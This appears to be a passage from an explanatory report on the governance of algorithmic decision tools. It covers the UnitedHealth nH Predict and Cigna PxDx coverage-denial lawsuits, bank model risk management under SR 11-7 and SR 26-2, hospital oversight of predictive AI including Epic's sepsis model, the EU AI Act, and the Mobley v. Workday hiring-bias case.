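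The plaintiffs' central allegation, in Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues' *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), is that nH Predict's "recommendations" dictated coverage in practice and that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from them. In the stays the motion lists, coverage ended after roughly 8 to 19 days, and one patient got no coverage for post-hospital care.

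Potter adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator could almost never depart from the prediction. If it applied to an average, she could extend one patient's stay but would have to shorten others to compensate. Either version would give staff a reason to follow the prediction even when the patient's condition suggested a different length of stay.

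Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, denies that the company uses naviHealth to make adverse coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Optum describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's recovery, which it shares with carers and facilities. Much of this could be true even if the plaintiffs are right, because a doctor may sign every denial while knowing that her employer expects stays to end on the predicted day.

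The plaintiffs also cite an October 2024 Senate investigation. By their summary, UnitedHealth's denial rate for claims for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The two rates can't show how much of the increase came from nH Predict, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures when it took over these reviews in 2019, and the pandemic began soon afterwards.

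### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into a contract. Both rest on coverage documents in which UnitedHealth promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The court will therefore examine whether the company kept that promise, and won't decide whether Lokken medically needed a twentieth day of care.

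The plaintiffs also rely on a promise to give members a written statement of all the reasons for a denial. If a doctor did rely on a predicted length of stay, an accurate statement would presumably have to mention the prediction.

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with a limited exchange of documents about whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused in September 2025, as Becker’s' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports, because splitting the work would cause delay and duplication. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge then ordered the company to hand over much of what the plaintiffs had asked for (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order*, 2026). Becker's lists the main items:

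- policies on claims for care after hospital, going back to January 2017
- documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict
- records of the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth
- documents about government investigations into its use of AI on claims
- performance reviews and pay records of care coordinators and medical directors
- documents about its internal AI review board, and the members' names
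- the names of staff involved in refusing coverage to 300 members

The plaintiffs didn't get the tool's source code, the medical guidelines behind it, or a complete set of employee disciplinary records. The source code is probably the least important of these. It would show how the tool predicts the length of a stay, while pay records and performance reviews can show what happened to employees who ignored the prediction. The missing disciplinary records matter more, because the plaintiffs allege that employees were disciplined for ignoring it.

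UnitedHealth argued that records from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict, were irrelevant. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the judge disagreed, reasoning that they could provide a baseline for how policies, incentives and evaluations changed. She ruled only on which evidence the plaintiffs may see and did not find that UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

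The plaintiffs have since argued that members overpaid for plans that promised human review (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). In response, UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from claiming damages over a price the company has filed with a regulator. The court let it add that defence on 1 September 2026, although the plaintiffs objected that it came too late (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry*, 2026).

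Under the court's May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs must ask by 31 December to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may change because the judge asked the parties in September to propose new ones. The Texas attorney general has opened a separate investigation into UnitedHealth's refusals of care (Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*).

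### The 90% error rate

News reports and social media posts often cite a 90% error rate for nH Predict. Potter traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed on appeal, though only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Out of 1,000 refusals, patients appeal two, and about 1.8 of those end in a reversal. Nobody has re-examined the other 998, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

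People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have the strongest cases, which would make the 90% figure too high for refusals in general. But some frail patients with strong cases may not appeal because they have nobody to help them. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, since the patient may have sent records that the reviewer never had.

Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023, that about 12% of the refusals were appealed, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. That makes about 307,000 reversals. If each one corrected a mistake, at least 9.6% of refusals were wrong, which is a far more useful minimum than 0.18%. The appeal rate is 60 times the one in the complaint, so the two rates almost certainly describe different kinds of refusal.

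An insurer could estimate how often its unappealed denials are wrong by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of them. If the doctors checked 400 and found 80 wrong, the true rate would probably be between 16% and 24%.

### Cigna's batches

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much simpler than nH Predict. When a bill arrives, the software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial.

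Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former doctor at the company told them. The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

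At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 80 doctors. Cigna could hardly have reviewed the claims individually without hiring many more people or sending fewer claims to review.

Cigna has responded that PxDx only matches codes and uses no AI. It says the system applies to a limited set of low-cost tests and procedures, helps it pay doctors faster, and can't deprive anyone of care because the treatment has already taken place. A denial can't take back treatment already given, but it may leave the patient with the bill. There is a reasonable case for refusing some claims by rule, since a doctor may need no time to see that a test has nothing to do with a diagnosis. But if the rule alone is good enough, the doctor's signature only makes the denial look like a medical judgement.

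Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it refused hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that state law requires. According to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Judge Dale Drozd later rejected some of their legal claims but left them room to continue. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In August 2026, the parties proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a class by 29 October and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share depositions so that Cigna's witnesses testify only once.

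### The rules on automated refusals

For coverage since January 2024, federal regulations require Medicare Advantage insurers to follow Medicare's coverage criteria and to consider each patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained that under these rules an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the criteria. CMS issued this guidance after Lokken's coverage had ended.

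California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied since January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. It covers algorithms and "other software tools" as well as AI, so an insurer in Cigna's position couldn't avoid the law by arguing that a matching rule isn't AI. The software also must not base its output solely on data about a group of patients. Insurers must review its performance periodically and let regulators inspect it.

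Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Maryland's closely follows California's, and Nebraska's forbids insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. The table compares the federal and Californian rules with those of Texas and Arizona. The last column lists evidence a company could use to show that it complied.

| Rule | Requirement for a refusal | Useful evidence |
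|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A doctor or other professional with suitable expertise reviews the individual patient against Medicare's criteria | A reassessment dated just before coverage ended, with findings on each criterion |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed, competent clinician decides after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | A log of the records the clinician opened, and reasons that refer to them |
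| Texas SB 815, in force since September 2025 | No automated system may make the decision, even partly | The system's output for each case, and the clinician's separate reasons |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | A medical director reviews each case individually, uses independent medical judgement and doesn't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | A separate, timed record for each case |

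Arizona's rule most directly addresses the signing of denials in batches. Its weakness is the word "solely", which also appears in Nebraska's law. A doctor who glances at one page of a file before accepting a recommendation could argue that she did not rely solely on the recommendation. Texas avoids this problem by banning even partial automation of the decision. But a tool that only suggests when to review a stay arguably makes no part of the decision, so Texas might still allow insurers to use nH Predict in the way UnitedHealth describes.

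State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 wouldn't have helped someone in Lokken's position even in California. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, as many large ones do. Medicare Advantage members depend mainly on CMS to enforce its rules, so a promise in UnitedHealth's own documents has become important in court.

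### Records that show whether review is real

UnitedHealth's latest internal audit found minor problems with how the company develops its medical policies, which set out when it approves care. But the audit did not evaluate how the company applies those policies, as Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*. An auditor would need records of completed cases to find out whether doctors really review them.

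The time spent on each case is the simplest record to check. A denial that took 1.2 seconds can't have involved reading the patient's notes. Averages can hide such quick denials. If a doctor denies 90 claims in one second each and spends 20 minutes on each of ten others, her average is about two minutes. An auditor should therefore look at the fastest denials and check whether the doctor opened the clinical notes.

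The auditor can check staff targets, pay and performance reviews to see what the company rewards. A target for matching predicted stays would be strong evidence against independent review. The auditor can also compare the predicted end dates with the dates coverage actually ended. Patients recover at different speeds, so if coverage nearly always ends on the predicted day, someone is probably following the prediction. Some end dates would cluster around the predicted day anyway if the tool influences when coordinators review a stay. An insurer could test for this by setting a random share of review dates without the tool and comparing how often, and when, doctors refuse coverage in each group.

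Reversal rates mean little unless the insurer also reports how many people appealed and re-examines some denials that nobody appealed. The insurer should also record why each denial was reversed. If the appeal reviewer reversed it after reading new test results, the first doctor may have done her job properly. If the reviewer had only the same file, the first doctor missed something in it, judged it differently or never read it, and the log of what she opened can help the insurer work out which.

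## Who inside the company answers for a model

An insurer's logs can show that its doctors sign denials without opening the files, but someone at the company needs the job of reading those logs and the power to stop the system. Banks have the most developed procedures for assigning that job. They call them model risk management, which means listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models a bank relies on. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026, after banks had spent fifteen years building their procedures around it.

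### The life of a credit model

Suppose a bank's car loan department wants a new model to score applicants. The table follows the model from its first record to its withdrawal. It shows a typical division of work, which varies between banks and is not a legal requirement.

| Step | What the bank records | Who signs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Purpose, inputs, users and restrictions | Model owner (the head of car lending) | Inventory manager, by rejecting an incomplete entry |
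| Risk tier | How much depends on the model | Model owner and risk function | Risk function, by insisting on a higher tier |
| Development file | Data, design choices and test results | Lead developer | Model owner |
| Independent validation | Faults, limits and necessary repairs | Lead validator | Lead validator, by failing the model |
| Approval | Conditions of use | Model risk committee | Committee or chief risk officer |
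| Monitoring | Performance against agreed limits | Model owner | Risk function, by restricting use |
| Change | Comparison of old and new versions | Model owner and lead validator | Lead validator |
| Retirement | Last day of use and an archived copy | Model owner | Risk function, if no approved replacement exists |

A bank's model inventory lists its models in use, in development and recently retired. Under SR 11-7, each entry was to include the dates of past and planned validations and the names of the people responsible. The inventory also makes faults easier to trace. If a credit bureau admits that it supplied wrong data in March, the bank can look up every model that used that data.

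The risk tier determines how much testing the model gets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7, bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Complexity and poor data add to the risk. A model used to decide $2 billion of car loans a year would go in the top tier, while one that predicts queues at branches might need little more than an entry in the inventory.

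These criteria mainly measure risk to the bank. The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 definition covered "adverse consequences" of any kind. A bank might therefore put a trial model for very small loans in a low tier because it can't lose much money on them, even if the model wrongly refuses hundreds of people. A bank that wants its tiers to reflect harm to applicants has to add its own criterion, such as whether the model affects a consequential decision.

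The developers document the model in enough detail for someone who has never seen it to understand how it works and where it fails. SR 11-7 warned that people who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, and advised banks to give them incentives to do so.

Model validation is testing by people independent of those who built the model. They examine its design and data, feed it extreme values, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 60 of 2,000 borrowers (3%) would default and 95 did, the validators would have the developers look for a cause, because chance alone would rarely push the number above about 75. Validators should also test the reasons the model produces for refusals.

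The validators can pass the model, fail it or recommend limits, such as using it only for applicants with at least two years of credit history until the developers reduce its errors for newer borrowers. Their report goes to a model risk committee, typically made up of senior managers from lending, risk, compliance and technology. SR 11-7 left the committee's membership to each bank. It did advise banks to give their risk staff authority to restrict a model, and to put a deadline on any exception that lets a model run before validation is complete.

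Once the model is in use, the owner monitors it, partly by reviewing loan officers' overrides. SR 11-7 treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve the results, as a sign that the model may need rebuilding.

When the developers adjust the model, the bank tests the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new one does no better, it needs more work before it replaces the old one. The bank should keep a working copy of every retired version in case of disputes.

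### Three lines of defence, a committee and a board

Banks often describe this division of labour as three lines of defence. The business unit that uses the model is the first line, and its head answers for how the model performs. The risk function is the second line. It includes the validators and can challenge the business unit or restrict the model.

Internal audit is the third line and checks whether the other two did their jobs. For the car loan model, an auditor would compare the inventory with the software that is running, look for overdue validations, and find out whether the lending staff kept to the committee's conditions. She wouldn't validate the model again. Under SR 11-7, an auditor who had helped to validate models was not supposed to assess the framework as a whole.

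The committee and senior management run these procedures, and the board is ultimately responsible. SR 11-7 expected the board or its delegates to approve the bank's model policies and review them every year. Few directors can judge a credit model for themselves, so their oversight depends heavily on what managers report to them.

SR 11-7 also explained that a bank can't leave the checking to the people who use a model, because they are less likely to question results that benefit them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on volume will complain about a model that turns away good customers, but perhaps not about one that approves weak ones. At a health insurer that saves money on each denial, the business unit has more reason to question wrongful approvals than wrongful denials, and patients have nobody there to complain for them.

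SR 11-7 therefore asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on these critics' incentives, competence and influence. The guidance suggested looking for evidence of influence in a pattern of cases where validation had led to changes in models or their use.

### The population stability index

A lender may wait a year or more to find out whether its new borrowers repay. Until then, it can at least check whether the people applying still resemble those on whom the developers built the model. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI):

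PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

The lender divides applicants into bands by score. For each band, e is the share of applicants expected from the development data, a is the actual share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half of the original applicants scored below 650, but 60% of this month's applicants do.

| Score | e | a | a − e | ln(a ÷ e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 650 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
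| 650 or more | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |

The sum is about 0.04. Both products are positive because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel out a fall in another.

By convention, lenders treat a PSI below 0.10 as stable, investigate values between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model above 0.25. With two bands that start out equal, the index reaches 0.10 when the split shifts to about 66 to 34 and 0.25 when it shifts to about 74 to 26. These limits do not adjust for the number of applicants. With ten bands and only 90 applicants in a month, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.10. A small lender should use fewer bands or combine several months.

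A low PSI doesn't mean the model is accurate. In a recession, applicants might have the same spread of scores as before but default twice as often, and the PSI would be zero. The index can also rise for harmless reasons, such as an advertising campaign that attracts unusually good borrowers. To find out what changed, the lender could calculate the index for each input as well as for the score. It still has to compare the model's predictions with repayments once it has the repayment data.

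### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Three federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the revised guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2. The agencies kept much of the procedure, including inventories, validation and effective challenge, but now ask for less of it from fewer banks.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
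|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervised, with simpler procedures for small ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Force | Banks should make their procedures consistent with it | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for departing from it |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's use and risks warrant |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | People independent enough to be objective; rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
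| Board | Ultimately responsible for the framework | No specific duties in the section on governance |

The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the threshold if the bank uses many complex models or does unusual business. This would probably include a $5 billion online lender that scores every applicant with machine learning. The guidance doesn't cover simple rules, whatever the bank's size. For example, a rule that automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy isn't a "model", even though the resulting decisions are just as firm as those based on a score.

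Despite the promise not to criticise, supervisors can still act if weak management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for having no inventory, but can step in once an unlisted model has caused serious losses or led the bank to give applicants false reasons for its decisions. This leaves applicants with less protection, since an inventory is meant to find the model before that happens.

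A fair argument for the change is that a community bank with one purchased scorecard doesn't need the same controls as a bank with thousands of models, and that a rigorous test by a colleague can be more useful than a superficial one by a separate department. But SR 11-7 already allowed small banks to do less. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

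### Generative and agentic AI

The revised guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with limited supervision. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a credit model made of decision trees but not a language model that extracts applicants' income from their bank statements, even if a misread figure goes straight into the credit model.

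Two American Banker articles disagree about what the exclusion means. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that it leaves banks to sort out agentic AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks' existing duties to manage risk still apply. A footnote in the guidance supports both views, since it directs banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for excluded tools but doesn't specify which controls.

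The agencies promised to ask the industry "in the near future" for information about its use of AI, including the excluded kinds. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described that request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that supervisors were already asking about AI in routine examinations.

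The OCC went furthest on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest. It describes sixteen areas an examiner might ask about, from a system's permitted uses to internal audit.

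The OCC suggests that banks may classify these systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This classification suits decisions about people better than a tier based on portfolio size. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the decision among the relevant factors. The framework also describes an inventory, named accountable executives, and approval at important stages.

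The OCC states that the framework sets no expectations for banks, so an examiner may ask to see an inventory of AI agents that a bank had no duty to keep. Many banks will probably prepare one anyway.

State officials want more. In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked federal supervisors to drop recent limits on criticising banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

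### What hospitals check

American hospitals have had no close equivalent of SR 11-7, and much of the evidence about what they do comes from surveys. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey for the federal health department. The share of hospitals using predictive AI within their electronic records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The figures below cover only the hospitals that used it.

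| What the hospital evaluated | Survey year | At least some models | Most or all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2023 | 80% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 2024 | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 2023 | 73% | 44% |
| Bias | 2024 | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | 2024 | 79% | 58% |

A study in the journal *Health Affairs* reported lower figures from the 2023 survey. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 61% tested them for accuracy on their own data and only 44% tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. The federal totals are probably higher mostly because they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The study's figures are close to the federal ones for hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

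In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether their models had been evaluated for accuracy, and 21% did so for bias. Only around 3% and 5%, respectively, reported doing no evaluation. The respondent was meant to be the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, the hospital probably has no usable inventory of its models.

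Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had more money or had built the models themselves. Paige Nong, lead author of the *Health Affairs* study, points out in McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, that poorer and rural hospitals buy models designed for patients who may look very different from their own. These hospitals may therefore have the most reason to test models locally but be the least able to do so.

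In 2024, 74% of hospitals reported that several parties were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The most common were a dedicated committee or task force (66%) and department heads (60%), followed by a clinical decision support committee (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Chang and colleagues compare this with banks' three lines of defence, and the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* advises hospitals to adopt that structure.

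The comparison is too generous, because a bank gives each line a different job and has one of them check the others. The survey asked only who was accountable for evaluation, so it can't rule out that four parties each assume another has done it. This is the problem of many hands again, and adding a committee can make it worse unless the hospital also decides who has the final say.

Hospitals' use of AI is growing faster than their arrangements for overseeing it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the previous year's share. The most common use was drafting clinical notes from recorded conversations. A hospital can't test a note-drafting tool with the accuracy measure it uses for a risk score, so it needs a committee that can judge errors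 in written notes.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and kills many hospital patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American vendor of electronic patient records, released a model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, often without testing it on their own patients.

Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an outside test that found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found 0.65.

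*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists several likely causes, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It outperformed the first version, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But the health systems needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients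 with sepsis.

The number of false alarms also varied. At the 60% setting, Michigan would get roughly 160 per 1,000 patients and MetroHealth in Cleveland about 40. All four systems had already adjusted the model to local data, so a hospital that makes this adjustment still needs a separate local test. Only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, and a hospital has to decide whether its nurses can handle so many alerts.

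### A bank's structure and a health system's

According to its annual report for 2023, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has a model risk function, separate from the model owners, that reviews and approves new models and material changes before the bank uses them. It must also approve each model's tier, which depends on the model's complexity, the exposure attached to it and how much the bank relies on it. The bank can grant exceptions that let a model run before approval, in which case the model risk function may require safeguards such as trading limits.

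Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has overseen its clinical algorithms through a committee since 2021. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes the procedure. The committee was managing 52 models at the time. A new model must pass the committee's checks as it moves from development to "silent" evaluation, in which it runs on current patients but clinicians don't see the results. Duke then tests whether the model is effective in practice before putting it into general use.

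A hospital that ran a silent trial would learn, before nurses received any sepsis alerts, that the alerts were set to trigger at the wrong score. A lender can also run a new credit model silently and compare its decisions with the old model's, but it will have no repayment records for the people the old model refused.

### The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001

The EU's AI Act will make some internal governance compulsory. Under Article 17, a vendor of a high-risk system must have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures covering design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The system must also set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A bank that builds its own credit model can meet most of these requirements by following EU financial rules on internal governance, except those on risk management,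 monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

Article 27 requires some organizations that use AI systems to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score individuals' creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A lender would have to describe how and how often it will use the model, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the model, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

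The lender must send the results to the market surveillance authority but can start without the authority's approval. Most private employers are exempt from Article 27, even when they use AI to screen job applicants. Both articles apply to credit and recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023. An outside auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and has managers review the results. The certificate is evidence that these procedures exist and that the company followed them, according to the records the auditor sampled.

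The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is accurate or fair. Two lenders with the same certificate could refuse very different numbers of good applicants. It covers only the activities named in its scope, so a vendor might hold one for its chatbot but not for its credit model. It also doesn't give a vendor the AI Act's legal presumption of compliance, which comes only from standards the EU has formally recognised for that purpose.

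### Whether anyone can stop a model

Critics complain that all this produces documents while the business unit does as it likes. They have a strong example in JPMorgan. In January 2012, nine months after the agencies issued SR 11-7, the bank's validators approved a new model for estimating possible losses in a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that the validators had been under pressure to hurry and tested the model too little, and that staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets. The new model roughly halved the estimated risk. The bank returned to the old one in May, and the portfolio lost about $6 billion.

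The validators' approval was on file, but they had too little influence to make the trading unit wait. At Earnest, the student lender that settled with Massachusetts, the compliance officer allegedly never even received the certificates that company policy required.

By contrast, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the patients arriving at the hospital, and the model was producing spurious alerts. The committee had the information and the authority to act. The hospital evidently turned the first version back on later, because Wong and colleagues report that all four of their health systems were using it until they adopted the second.

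Other health care organisations have been slower to act on the evidence, and more than 100 were still using the first version in August 2025, three years after Epic released its replacement. Some may have tested it and found it good enough, since its AUROC was 0.84 at the best of the four systems. But a hospital that has never tested it has no basis for deciding to keep it.

A company can find out whether its committee has any power by counting the models it rejected, restricted or withdrew. A count of zero is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate, because developers may fix their models before the committee meets. The company should also check how often business units met the committee's conditions on time, and how long a model kept running after the first serious warning. It could also give its validators a model with a deliberate fault and see whether they find it.

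Authority to stop a model is also worth little if the company can't operate without the model. At 12 minutes per file, the lender with 10,000 applications a day and six loan officers would need about 286 officers to replace its software, so a committee that switched the model off would in effect close the business. If the lender keeps the previous approved version ready to run and practises switching to it, the committee can stop a faulty model the same day.

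## How vendors and their customers divide responsibility

A company that buys a model can validate it before use, but depends on the vendor for much of the information it needs, such as how the model was trained and where it failed in testing. The company makes the decisions and usually holds the records of how they turned out. If a hiring tool rejects qualified older applicants, the vendor can say it only supplies scores, and the employer can say it only uses a product whose workings it can't see.

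### The case against Workday

The leading American test of who is responsible is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that began in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he alleges that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50. He also says Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there.

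Mobley infers that Workday's algorithms rejected him because of his race, age or disability. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but not necessarily AI, because an employer can set a simple rule that rejects anyone who answers "no" to a required question.

#### The vendor as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing who advances. At that stage she had to take Mobley's allegations as true.

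She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know. Their ignorance means they haven't discriminated intentionally, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

The ruling in Mobley v. Workday doesn't make every software company an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others. Products often fall between the two. The more criteria a customer sets, the more the tool resembles a spreadsheet, so vendors have a legal reason to make their products configurable and to emphasise that customers are in charge.

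Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because he had alleged no facts that suggested intent. She let him continue with his disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof of intent. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported him against Workday's motion to dismiss, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. The order doesn't prevent private plaintiffs from bringing disparate impact claims.

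#### The age claims and the ruling of June 2026

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine describe this preliminary certification as the first of two steps, and say it has a low bar. People must opt in to such a collective action, and the defendant can ask the court to break it up once both sides have exchanged evidence.

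Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a Workday feature that compares an application with the job posting and grades the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought the central question, whether Workday's AI puts applicants over 40 at a disadvantage, was the same for everyone. When Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

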